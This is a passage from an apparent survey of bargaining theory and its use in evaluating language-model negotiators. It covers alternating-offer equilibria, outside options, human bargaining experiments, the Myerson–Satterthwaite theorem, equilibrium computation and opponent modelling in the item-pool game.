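A random ending weakens this effect because no player knows which offer will be the last. *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of eight games for language models, includes a negotiation game with eight safe rounds. After that, the game has a 20% chance of ending in each round, and both players score zero if it ends without a deal. An 80% chance of continuing has the same effect on expected payoffs as a discount factor of 0.8. If the prize is divisible and the players know each other's values, the player who proposes when the risk begins should get 1/1.8, or 56%, and the other 44%. Neither would accept less earlier, because waiting through the first eight rounds carries no risk.

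In Li and Wellman's 30-round setting, the discounting and the random ending together give a discount factor of about 0.82, so a deadline 30 offers away has almost no effect on the split. Another option is to hide the deadline. *GLEE* (2024), a benchmark that includes bargaining over a sum of money based on Rubinstein's model, varies whether the players know when the game will end.

Actual play can be much less orderly. Lin and colleagues print part of a game in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, two models from 2024, divided nine items worth 30 points in total to each player. In round 8, GPT-4o mini accepted an offer, citing the growing risk that the game would end. It calculated that the offer was worth 23 points, but under its own valuations the offer was worth 14. Claude got 15 points and kept three items that were worth nothing to it but 2 points each to GPT-4o mini. The deadline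 may have hastened the agreement, but the poor result also came from GPT-4o mini's arithmetic error and the failure to give it those three items.

### What whole items change

A player dividing money can improve an offer by a penny, but in the pool game the smallest concession is a whole item, which can make the effect of the last offer permanent.

Suppose A and B again divide three books, two hats and a ball, both know all the values, γ is 0.9, and each gets zero points if they fail to agree. If A makes the last effective offer, it can claim all 10 points. One offer earlier, B must give A at least 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, so it proposes (9, 2), which gives A 9 points and B 2. One offer before that, A must leave B at least 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, and its best proposal is again (9, 2). B would prefer (8, 4), but A would refuse it because waiting a round for 9 points is worth 8.1.

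The same reasoning applies at every earlier offer, so the deal stays at (9, 2) no matter how many rounds the designer adds. If B makes the last effective offer and there are at least two possible offers, the deal is (3, 9). With a divisible prize, extra rounds would bring these two outcomes closer together.

Removing the deadline does not restore a single equilibrium outcome either. Any of the five deals (3, 9), (6, 8), (7, 6), (8, 4) and (9, 2) can be an equilibrium outcome, with both players proposing it every time. At each of these deals, a player loses less by waiting a round than by conceding the next item.

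Heavier discounting solves the problem in this example. If γ is 0.82, A would accept 8 points rather than wait for 9, and the players can move along the frontier step by step. With eight or more possible offers, they settle on (6, 8) regardless of who proposes last. This deal also has the highest Nash product if both players get zero without a deal. A designer who wants to limit the effect of the last offer therefore has to base the discount factor on the size of the items.

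### When an outside option matters

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) explains that *GLEE* includes an outside option because rejecting an offer would otherwise only delay the game, which would encourage players to accept bad prices.

In Rubinstein's game, a better outside option does not always earn a player a better deal. Let δ be 0.9, and suppose player 2 can respond to an offer by leaving and taking an outside option worth d, while player 1 has none. Without the option, player 2 would get δ/(1 + δ), or about 0.47. If d is 0.4, player 2 would do worse by leaving, so player 1 can ignore a threat to leave and still offer 0.47. If d is 0.6, player 2 would rather leave than accept 0.47, so player 1 has to offer 0.6, but no more than that.

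Binmore, Shaked and Sutton studied the outside-option principle in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989). Under this principle, a player's outside option affects the outcome only if it is worth more than what the player would get from bargaining anyway. If Nash's solution is applied with the outside options as the disagreement point, each player receives the value of its option plus half of the remaining surplus, so even an option worth less than the bargaining share can affect the outcome.

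| Player 2's option | Its share if it may leave at will | Its share if the option is Nash's disagreement point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The choice of column depends on how a player ends up with its outside option. The middle column assumes that the player chooses to leave. If chance can end the talks and leave both players with their outside options, even a poor option affects the deal, because each player risks ending up with it. The opener then gets its own option plus 1/(1 + δ) of the surplus, where δ is the chance that the talks continue. As the risk of a breakdown shrinks, the division approaches the split in the right-hand column.

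In the game used by Smithline and colleagues, players may exit voluntarily and must exit at the round limit. In a short game, the forced exit means that player 1's last effective offer needs only to match player 2's outside option, and player 1 can keep the rest. Player 2's outside option therefore sets a minimum for player 2's payoff, while player 1's matters only if it is worth more than player 1 could get from a deal.

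This also affects how researchers should score deals. In the earlier example, raising A's outside option from 4 points to 5 moved the Nash solution from (6, 8) to (7, 6). With alternating offers, a γ of 0.82, voluntary exit and plenty of rounds, the deal would stay at (6, 8), because A already gets more than 5. B would have to give up the ball only if A's option rose above 6. With A's option at 5, an agent playing B that correctly ignored A's threat would get a lower score on surplus-based Nash welfare than one that gave in.

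### How people bargain

Ochs and Roth (1989) tested the finite model with people dividing a shrinking prize. They varied the number of rounds and the players' discount factors, and found that neither had the predicted effect on opening offers. The first player tended to do better than the second, even where the predicted split favored the second player.

Researchers in Norway and Denmark later repeated three of these treatments, with 50 people and 250 games in each. In a two-round game where player 2's discount factor was 0.4, player 1 should have offered 40% and offered 42.3% on average. Raising the factor to 0.6 should have raised the offer to 60%, but the average was 45.4%. In a three-round version with factors of 0.6 for player 1 and 0.4 for player 2, the predicted offer was 16% and the average was 43.4%. Testing only the first treatment would therefore have seemed to support the theory.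 Players also rejected between 12% and 23% of opening offers, when in theory they should have rejected none. Offers still didn't match the theory when players were paid later instead of the prize shrinking.

Some of Ochs and Roth's players rejected an offer and then asked for less money than they had just turned down. Suppose player 2 refuses 30% of the prize, the prize shrinks to 40% of its value, and player 2 then asks for 60% of what remains. Even if player 1 agrees, player 2 gets only 24% of the original prize. Ochs and Roth found a similar pattern in data from earlier experiments and suggested that the players cared about something besides money, and fairness is an obvious candidate.

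Fairness cannot be the whole explanation. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) reports three-round games in which the equilibrium offer was $1.25, an even split was $2.50, and the average offer was $2.11. Computer records of which information the players looked up showed that they looked only a limited way ahead. Players had no need to be fair to robots, yet offered them only a little less. People quickly learned backward induction when taught it, but when they then bargained with untrained partners, offers ended up about halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11.

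This makes the equilibrium a poor target for an agent that bargains with people. In the three-round treatment, an agent that followed the theory and offered 16% would probably have had many offers rejected. People do respond to the rules, though not always for strategic reasons. In *Early or Late Conflict Settlement in a Variety of Games*, participants played eight alternating-offer games in repeated cycles, 48 plays in all. Announced rule changes had strong effects, which the study attributes to norms of fairness and efficiency. Experience made little difference.

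When people bargain over several items, they also have to find out which trades are worthwhile. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023), buyers and sellers negotiated over three items. The computer drew the buyer's value and the seller's cost for each item at random from 0 to 33, so only about half the items were worth trading. Players could make, accept and cancel price offers at any time, but could not chat. Negotiations could not break down in the first minute, but after that they had a 4% chance of breaking down every ten seconds. The experiments involved 930 people, 510 of them in the six main treatments.

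Bochet and colleagues let some players offer a single price for a bundle of items and had others negotiate each item separately. They also varied whether players knew only their own values or costs, also knew the total possible gain from trade, or knew everything. In theory, knowing the total gain is enough for an efficient deal if players can offer bundles. Suppose the buyer values each item at 50 and the seller's costs are 40, 90 and 40, so the total gain is 20. If the buyer can make only one set of offers, it can offer 30 for any one item, 80 for any two or 130 for all three, and each offer would leave it a profit of 20. The only offer the seller can accept without losing money is 80 for the first and third items, which are the two that the buyer values above their cost. If the players instead make alternating offers, the same approach leads to an efficient deal with Rubinstein's split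 of the gain.

The results partly support this. The rates of trade below are for items with a gain of 8 or less, where, in theory, hidden information should do the most harm.

| What players knew | Offers allowed | Share of small-gain items traded |
|---|---|---|
| own values or costs only | both kinds pooled | 57% |
| also the total gain | single items only | 54% |
| also the total gain | bundles | 72% |
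| everything | both kinds pooled | 81% |

For items with a gain above 15, the pattern reversed. Players who knew only their own values or costs traded 91% of them, compared with 79% for players who knew everything. Bochet and colleagues attribute this to conflicting ideas of a fair share and to a greater willingness to risk a breakdown by holding out for better terms. Hidden information can therefore sometimes help people reach agreement by keeping them from fighting over who gains more.

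Players alternated offers even though no rule required it, and they typically proposed a price halfway between the two sides' latest demands. They also tended to start with single items, although trading one item early meant they no longer knew how much gain remained in the others.

Unlike in this experiment, players in the pool game have no money and can make only one offer at a time, so they cannot present a menu of prices. With enough rounds, they can still propose packages of similar value to themselves one by one and see which the other side accepts. Bochet and colleagues found that players took longest to compromise on bundles and that a single take-it-or-leave-it offer hinders bundling, so they recommend rules that allow repeated offers.

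## What theory says when each side's values are hidden

In Rubinstein's model, players agree at once because each can work out what the other will accept. When values or outside options are hidden, players have to guess, and even rational players can agree late or miss a deal that would have helped both. Better bargaining rules can reduce these losses, but in some settings no rules can eliminate them.

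### Types and beliefs

Game theorists assume that each player's type, here its private values and outside option, is drawn at random with probabilities that both players know. Each player sees its own type and holds a belief about the other's, which is a probability for each type the other player might have.

Suppose A and B know each other's values for the books, hats and ball, and A has no outside option. B's outside option is worth 1 point with probability three quarters and 7 points otherwise, and only B knows which. A makes a single offer, which B can accept or refuse. If A proposes (9, 2), B accepts only if its outside option is worth 1 point, so A expects 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 points. If A proposes (6, 8), B always accepts and A gets 6. A therefore does best to propose (9, 2), given what it knows. One time in four, B refuses and takes 7 points while A gets nothing, although (6, 8) would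 have been better for both.

In a longer game, B's moves also carry information. A refusal makes it more likely that B has the good option, and B knows that A will draw this conclusion. The players' plans therefore depend on their beliefs, and their beliefs depend on the plans. The usual solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which a theorist can construct and check in four steps:

1. Write a plan for every type of each player, covering every situation in which it might have to move.
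2. Assign the player a belief in each of those situations.
3. Check that every planned move is the best one available, given that belief and what both players plan to do afterwards.
4. Check that the beliefs follow from the plans by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.

The last check, that beliefs follow Bayes' rule, works only for situations that can arise under the players' plans. If no type would ever make a certain offer, the rule doesn't determine what the other player should conclude from it. Definitions of the equilibrium differ in how far they restrict beliefs in such situations.

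### Delay as proof

Suppose a seller has an item worth nothing to them. The buyer values it at $10 with probability 30% and at $4 with probability 70%. The buyer opens with a price, and the seller can either accept it or name a final price one round later. Each round of delay halves the value of a deal. The $4 buyer has the stronger bargaining position because it has less to lose.

In one equilibrium, a buyer who values the item at $10 offers $5, and the seller accepts. A buyer who values it at $4 offers $1. The seller concludes from this offer that the buyer's value is $4, refuses, and sells for $4 a round later. The $10 buyer could also offer $1 and wait to buy at $4, but the delay would reduce the worth of its $6 profit to $3, which is less than the $5 profit from buying immediately. Waiting therefore proves that a buyer has a low value, but it halves the value of the sale.

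There are also equilibria without delay, in which both types of buyer open with the same price and the seller accepts. Any price from $2 to $4 works. Suppose the price is $3. The seller learns nothing from the offer, since both types make it, and the best it could do by refusing is to charge $4 a round later, which is worth $2 now. Neither type of buyer gains by offering $2.50 instead if the seller would take that as a sign of a $10 buyer, refuse and demand $10. No buyer offers $2.50 in this equilibrium, so nothing contradicts the seller's belief, though it may look unreasonable.

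Rational play in this small game can therefore produce an immediate deal at many different prices, or a delay, so an agent that departs from one equilibrium may be following another. Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing (2016), in *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations*, found the same difficulty in bargaining over several items. If players know the total gain available, every equilibrium of a suitable game is efficient, but slight uncertainty about the total adds many equilibria that depend on extreme beliefs. These extra equilibria disappear if players occasionally make moves by mistake, because every offer then has some chance of occurring.

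### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

In the example with a single offer, a referee could prevent the failure by always imposing (6, 8). Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether some procedure could always achieve efficient trade between a buyer and a seller. They proved that none can under the following conditions:

- A seller owns one indivisible object, and a buyer can pay for it with money.
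- Each trader knows its own value for the object, and the two values are independent random draws.
- Each value can fall anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap.
- Both traders are risk-neutral, and each one's satisfaction is the sum of its money and its value for the object if it has it.
- Participation is voluntary, so a trader who knows its own value never expects to lose by taking part.
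- Nobody outside the bargain subsidises it.

Under these conditions, no bargaining game has an equilibrium in which the object is sold exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does, however many rounds the game lasts. Any equilibrium of any game is equivalent to a procedure in which the traders report their values to a referee and do best by reporting them honestly. It is therefore enough to show that no such procedure leads to a sale in exactly those cases.

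An example from Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing shows where the conflict comes from. Alice has a rug that is worth $0 or $8 to her and $2 or $10 to Bob, with all four combinations equally likely. They should trade unless her value is $8 and his is $2. Suppose they trade in all three other cases, at prices that leave neither worse off, and let p be the price when her value is $0 and his is $10.

Let p be the price when Alice values the rug at $0 and Bob values it at $10. If Alice's value is $0, she can pretend it is $8. She then sells only to the $10 Bob, but for at least $8. If she is honest, she sells to the $10 Bob for p and also to the $2 Bob for at most $2, so honesty is best for her only if p is at least $6. If Bob's value is $10, he can pretend it is $2. He then pays the $0 Alice at most $2 and gives up only the purchase from the $8 Alice, on which he could gain at most $2. Honesty is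 best for him only if p is at most $4, so no price keeps both of them honest. The best procedure that does so leaves the rug unsold one time in six when the gain from trade is only $2, which lowers the expected gain from $3.50 to $3.33.

For a continuous case, suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a game in which the buyer and seller each name a price at the same moment. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, a seller with value s and a buyer with value b name

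seller's price = ⅔s + 25, buyer's price = ⅔b + 8⅓.

The buyer and seller trade only if the rug is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller. For example, if it is worth $40 to the seller and $60 to the buyer, the seller asks for $51.67 and the buyer offers $48.33, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $20. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game has a higher expected gain in this setting.

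The traders miss about 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the least to gain. The expected gain is $14.06 out of a possible $16.67, or about 84%. The theorem rules out perfect efficiency, but the unavoidable loss can be fairly small. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, which analysed about 265,000 bargaining sequences from the wholesale used-car trade, found that the best outcome possible with hidden values was close to full efficiency. Actual bargaining fell short of that outcome, so hidden information cannot be the only cause of the losses.

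### Does the theorem cover the pool game?

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* cites the theorem as ruling out any efficient and honest procedure. That claim is too broad even for a single object, because it omits the condition that participation is voluntary. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention earlier mechanisms that are efficient and honest without a subsidy, but some people would expect to lose by taking part in them. The study's coloured-chip game resembles the theorem's setting in some ways, and more closely than the pool game does. Its players own chips from the start, their values vary continuously, and everyone values green chips equally, so green chips serve as money.

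With no outside options, a simple procedure for the pool game is efficient, honest and voluntary. A takes every item it values, and B gets whatever is left. A has nothing to gain by lying, B's report has no effect, and B can do no worse than the zero it would get without a deal. The result is Pareto-efficient because any change that helped B would take something A values. Without money, even a very lopsided division can be efficient. If the players could pay each other, an efficient division would also have to maximise their total gain, because otherwise they could change the allocation and compensate whoever lost.

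Fairness is harder to combine with honesty. Suppose a referee asks both players for their values and imposes the deal with the highest Nash product. If both tell the truth, the result is (6, 8). But if A knows B's values, it can claim that books and hats are worth 2 points each to it and the ball nothing. The referee then gives A both hats and a book, which raises A's true score to 7 and lowers B's to 6. A therefore sometimes has a reason to lie, but neither this example nor the theorem settles whether every fair procedure must fail when A is uncertain about B's values.

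Hidden outside options can bring the impossibility back. Suppose A and B each have an outside option worth 0 points with probability three quarters and 8.5 points otherwise. Each knows only its own option, and either can refuse any deal. If only one player has the 8.5-point option, that player must get at least 9 points in an efficient deal. This leaves at most 3 points for A if B has the option, or 2 for B if A has it. If both have the 8.5-point option, they should make no deal.

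A player with no alternative to a deal can pretend to have the good alternative. It then gets at least 9 points if the other player has no alternative either, and zero otherwise. For honesty to be worthwhile, a deal between two players with no alternatives would have to give A at least 8 points and B at least 8⅓. No allocation gives them more than 14 points in total, so even without money, no voluntary procedure that makes honesty worthwhile can always be efficient in this game.

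Values in the pool game are also whole numbers, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that their theorem can fail when values do not vary continuously. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal probabilities, a fixed price of 2 produces exactly the right trades. Discrete values don't always prevent the conflict, however, since it still arises in the example of Alice's single rug. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped a different condition, that a trader's payoff is the value of the object plus money, and found that efficient trade is then possible in some cases.

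*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two people who can trade two different assets for money. Efficient trade depends on who owns the assets and on whether they are complements (worth more together than separately) or substitutes (worth less together).

| Initial ownership | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person owns both | impossible | possible |
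| Each person owns one | possible | impossible |

If each person owns one of two complements, for example, each will pay a lot to complete the pair, and this can leave enough value to reward both for honesty. The pool game fits none of the four cases, because nobody owns the items at the start, there is no money, and a set is worth the sum of its items' values. Researchers therefore cannot rely on the 1983 theorem and have to work out what is achievable for their own rules and distribution of types.

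### Linking many decisions

If the same people face many similar decisions, a referee can limit how often they make each claim about their preferences. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005; final version 2007) begins with two people voting between two options. Each may care a little or a lot. On a single vote, anyone would claim to care a lot to win a tie. With two votes, the referee can ask which one matters more, and a person has good reason to answer honestly.

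One general procedure fixes how many times each person must report each possible value. Suppose a seller has 100 objects to sell to the same buyer, and its value for each is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The seller must report each value exactly 20 times, so it can exaggerate its value for one object only by understating its value for another. A referee then treats the reports as true and applies the desired rule to each object.

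Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that as the number of decisions grows, the players can be almost entirely truthful in equilibrium, and every equilibrium approaches the intended average payoffs. The procedure needs no money, but it requires that the decisions be independent, that each player's total value be the sum of their values for the separate decisions, that the referee know how often each value occurs, and that no other rule be better for everyone on average. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound on the number of lies, but the main theorem still holds.

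The rule that the pool is worth 10 points to each player resembles this budget, because a player who claims to value hats highly has fewer points left to claim for books. But the fixed total is a much weaker constraint. In the example, it still leaves 14 possible valuations for B, and A's false report to the referee also adds up to 10. With only three types of item, there are too few decisions for chance variations to average out. The values are also not independent, because a high value for one type leaves less for the others. In the game itself, players don't have to report their values.

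Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing replaced the referee with ordinary offers and counter-offers. Suppose Alice has four rugs, and each of the four combinations of her value and Bob's applies to exactly one rug. Both know that three rugs should change hands for a total gain of $14, but neither knows which three. If they negotiate each rug separately, no equilibrium is efficient. Alice has a reason to start with high prices on the two rugs she values at $0, so that Bob buys the one he values at $10 first and the other only later.

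If the players can instead price every possible set of rugs, all equilibria are efficient. For example, Alice can ask $15 for any set that contains the two rugs she doesn't value and one of the others, and Bob then picks the set with the largest total gain. *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, 2025) supports the theory with laboratory experiments and extends the theory and the experiments to cases in which the total gain is uncertain. Bochet and colleagues' results for bundles are also consistent with the theory.

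These results give some reason to expect that full-pool offers help. However, the efficiency result for rugs may not hold for books, hats and balls, because players in the pool game usually don't know the largest total they could reach and don't have the money or price menus that Alice and Bob can use.

### Computing an equilibrium

To compare an agent with equilibrium play, a researcher has to compute the equilibrium. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) presents an algorithm for doing this in two-player games. It adapts counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method that goes through the whole game many times. On each pass, the method calculates how much better each move would have done than the current plan, then makes the better moves more likely.

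The new version calculates these differences using the player's beliefs about what has happened so far, and updates them after every pass. It uses Bayes' rule to set beliefs in situations that can arise under the current plans. In all other situations, it divides belief equally among the histories that the plans make most plausible. The final plan is an average over all the passes.

Konicki and colleagues proved that the method converges in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but the pool game is not zero-sum. They also tested the method on about 2,000 models of an abstract non-zero-sum game derived from the card game Goofspiel. After 500 passes, the most a player could gain by changing a single move averaged about 0.01, with payoffs around 10. Each full series of models needed only 2 or 3 gigabytes of memory. Running times were somewhat longer than the standard method's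 but of the same order of magnitude.

They then applied the method to a version of the pool game without language. The game had five to seven items of up to three types, worth a total of 10 points to each player. Both players moved in each of the five rounds, and the discount factor was 0.99. Each player's outside option was a private set of items. When making an offer, a player could also reveal whether this set was worth more than 5 points, but could not lie about it.

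Even this game is too large to solve directly. A pool of three, one and two items can be divided in 24 ways, and the choice of whether to reveal doubles this to 48 possible offers. Over ten turns, that makes more than 10¹⁶ sequences of offers for each draw of types. Konicki and colleagues therefore built and solved a small model containing only some of the possible strategies. They trained a neural network to find a better response to the solution, added some of its moves to the model, and repeated the process.

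In 25 trials, the models came close to an equilibrium of the full game, but guiding the search with perfect Bayesian equilibrium had no clear advantage over using Nash equilibrium. Konicki and colleagues suggest that this is because players in the models often revealed their signals early, which left little uncertainty. The choice of pools may also have made the game easier. One of the five pools had five identical items. If the total is 10 points, each item must be worth 2 points to both players, so they had no hidden values and no useful trades. The method can therefore help with games of this size, but only through a simplified model.

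### Language models against a Bayesian benchmark

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, chose a game simple enough for an exact benchmark. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, which the seller considers equally likely. The two sides alternate offers for up to ten rounds, with messages attached, and both get zero if they fail to agree. Both know each side's discount factor.

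In the benchmark equilibrium, a buyer who opens reveals its demand through its offer, and the seller accepts. If the seller opens, the high-demand buyer accepts, while the low-demand buyer refuses and counters in round two, so delay again proves a strong position. Bargaining lasts 1.25 rounds on average, and hidden information causes almost no loss. This is consistent with the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, because only the buyer has private information and trade is always worthwhile.

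Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models, using three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set of 2,160, each model negotiated against a copy of itself. The table shows the results of this set by tier, from each company's strongest model (flagship) to its older baseline. A loss-making deal left either side with a negative expected profit.

| Models | Deals reached | Rounds | Share of possible surplus | Share after discounting | Loss-making deals |
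|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All nine | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Benchmark | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | none |

The models usually found good contracts but took too long. They lost 21% to 34% of the possible surplus to delay, depending on the discount factors. Stronger models found better contracts but used more rounds, so discounting removed their advantage. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for instance, captured 98.7% of the surplus before discounting and 50.8% after. How much this matters depends on how harmful delay really is, since a round between language models takes only seconds.

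Part of the delay came from sellers' opening offers, which averaged 60.5 units, about halfway between what the two kinds of buyer needed. In the benchmark, a seller makes an offer that the high-demand buyer will accept and the low-demand buyer will refuse. Buyers who opened did behave much as in the benchmark, with high-demand buyers asking for 77.8 units on average and low-demand buyers for 41.6.

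Bargaining games can have several equilibria, so extra rounds alone do not prove that a model played badly. Agreeing to a loss-making deal is clearly a mistake, because a player can always refuse and get zero, and the prompts included an instruction to reject such deals. Almost all the loss-making deals involved GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the study without a reasoning mode.

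Liang and Xu compared how four factors affected the buyer's share of the surplus: patience (the discount factors stated in the prompt), model tier, the buyer's type and who made the opening offer. Together, these factors explained only 15.4% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, or about 14% of the total.

The comparison also left out which company made the model, although this had a large effect on the results. When models negotiated against copies of themselves, buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. In another 1,440 negotiations between flagship models from different companies, swapping the buyer and seller changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. Changing the discount factors, which represent each side's patience, moved it by about 35 points. Patience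 was therefore the strongest influence that Liang and Xu tested, although most of the variation in individual outcomes had other causes.

The models responded to patience less than the theory predicts. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the buyer received 40.2% of the surplus, compared with a predicted share of about 13%. When the discount factors were swapped, the buyer received 70.9%, compared with a predicted 91% or so. People in Ochs and Roth's experiments also ended up closer to an even split than the theory predicts.

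The main patterns held in variations of the experiment. Without messages, the models reached deals in 96.4% of negotiations and captured 92.8% of the surplus before discounting. In a separate comparison, removing discount factors from the prompts lengthened negotiations from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds but did not significantly change contract quality.

Liang and Xu also tested whether a firm could gain by giving its agent a discount factor different from its own. When the firm's true factor was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers with the true figure, but five did better as buyers with a lower one. GPT-4o-mini earned 278 more as a buyer when its prompt gave 0.7. However, the other side always saw the same figure as the agent. A firm that changed only its own agent's prompt would not change what the other side believed, so it might not get the same benefit.

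## Inferring the other side's values

In the pool game, a player's offers are evidence of what it wants. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each player knows which offers every type of opponent would make, so it can infer from an offer which types might have made it. Real agents seldom know this, so they have to make simpler assumptions about how opponents behave.

*Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) defines opponent modelling as learning about the other side from the offers that agents exchange. An agent may try to learn the opponent's values, its deadline, which offers it would accept or what it will propose next. A good model can help both players by making useful trades easier to find.

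### Working back from an offer

Suppose A and B are again dividing three books, two hats and a ball. The pool is worth 10 points to B, so A starts with 14 possible valuations for B. B opens by asking for all the books and the ball. A assumes nobody would open by asking for items worth less than 7 points to them.

If a hat is worth h points to B, this offer gives B 10 − 2h points, which is at least 7 only if h is 0 or 1. This is true of seven of the 14 valuations. The last two columns show what B would get from two possible counter-offers, each worth 7 points to A.

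| Book, hat, ball (value to B) | B's opening offer | A takes the hats and a book | A takes the hats and the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 7 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 2, 0, 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 3, 0, 1 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| 0, 1, 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 5 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

A still can't tell whether B mainly wants the books or the ball. But a hat is worth at most 1 point to B in every row and 3 points to A, so A knows it should keep both hats. A also knows to ask for a book rather than the ball, because taking a book leaves B with at least 6 points in every row, while taking the ball could leave B with nothing.

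The last row shows B's true values. If A asked for a book and B agreed, A would get 7 points and B would get 6. A would gain one point compared with accepting B's opening offer, so the extra round is worth it only if the discount factor is above 6/7, or about 0.86.

### If B is bluffing

This reasoning assumes that B asks for at least 7 points. Suppose B has the same true values but opens by asking for two books and both hats, which are worth only 6 points to it. The same rule then leaves A with just four valuations, all of which make a hat worth at least 2 points to B, so A has ruled out B's true values.

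B now offers to give up both hats for the third book and the ball. A believes that this deal would give B at most 6 points, and that B would have at most 4 if A also took a book. A therefore concludes that it can't ask for more and accepts. The outcome is (6, 8), so the bluff has earned B 2 more points than (7, 6) would have.

Once A has assigned B's true valuation a probability of zero, Bayes' rule can never raise it, because the rule multiplies the old probability by a factor based on the new evidence. A could protect itself by treating low opening demands as unlikely instead of impossible. Suppose A starts with 14 equally likely valuations and thinks B is four times as likely to make this opening offer if it is worth at least 7 points to B. The four valuations that fit then have a combined probability of 62%, and the true one, which is not among them, keeps about 4%. Later offers can raise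 that figure, but A will learn more slowly from an honest opponent. B can also mislead A with messages, which B can send without losing points.

### Automated negotiators before language models

Researchers had worked on inferring an opponent's values for about two decades before they gave the problem to language models. Baarslag and colleagues surveyed opponent models from 1997 to 2014 and found that most relied on a small set of common learning techniques. They also noted that people may exchange only ten or so offers in a negotiation, while automated agents can exchange thousands in less than a minute. A method that needs hundreds of offers is of little use in "Deal or No Deal", where each player has five turns.

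The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, or ANAC, has compared such agents every year since 2010. Its early rounds ran on GENIUS, a Java program built at Delft University of Technology and Bar-Ilan University for running negotiating agents against each other. All the 2026 leagues used NegMAS, a newer Python platform. ANAC's *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026* (2026) describes one of these leagues, which paired agents with people, who could reply in ordinary language.

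Many of these agents separate the question of how much to demand from the question of which items to demand. A concession schedule answers the first. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings introduced an influential family of schedules in 1998, and Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, describe them as functions that turn the deadline and the opponent's conduct into a next offer. A common version depends only on time:

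target = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × (1 − t^(1/e)),

where t is the fraction of the time that has passed and e controls how early the agent concedes. The table shows the targets of an agent that starts by demanding 10 points and will go down to 5.

| Time used | Concedes early (e = 3) | Concedes steadily (e = 1) | Concedes late (e = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 25% | 6.9 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
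| 50% | 6.0 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| 75% | 5.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Negotiation researchers call late conceders "Boulware" agents, after a General Electric executive known for making one offer and refusing to move. If A and B both conceded early, their targets would first allow a deal after 51% of the time had passed. If both conceded late, that would rise to 93%. When a late conceder meets an early one, the late conceder gets whichever of (7, 6) and (6, 8) it prefers. Holding out therefore gets an agent a better deal against a softer opponent, but against an equally stubborn one it wastes time and can leave both without a deal.

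ANAC's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026) shows that holding out can produce uneven results. In a May 2026 test run, a Boulware agent, which holds out, came first of five with an average score of 5,075 out of 10,000. It scored zero in at least a quarter of its 280 negotiations, probably because they ended without a deal, but at least 6,401 in half of them. The competition's default agent averaged 4,862 and never scored below 446. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026) reports an earlier run, in March, in which the default agent outscored the Boulware agent by 5,155 to 4,686. Both runs came before the entry deadline, so neither result was final.

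An opponent model helps an agent decide which items to demand. If A's target is 7 points, it can ask for the two hats and a book, which leaves B 6 points, or for three books, a hat and the ball, which leaves B only 1. Both offers are worth the same to A, but B is much more likely to accept the first.

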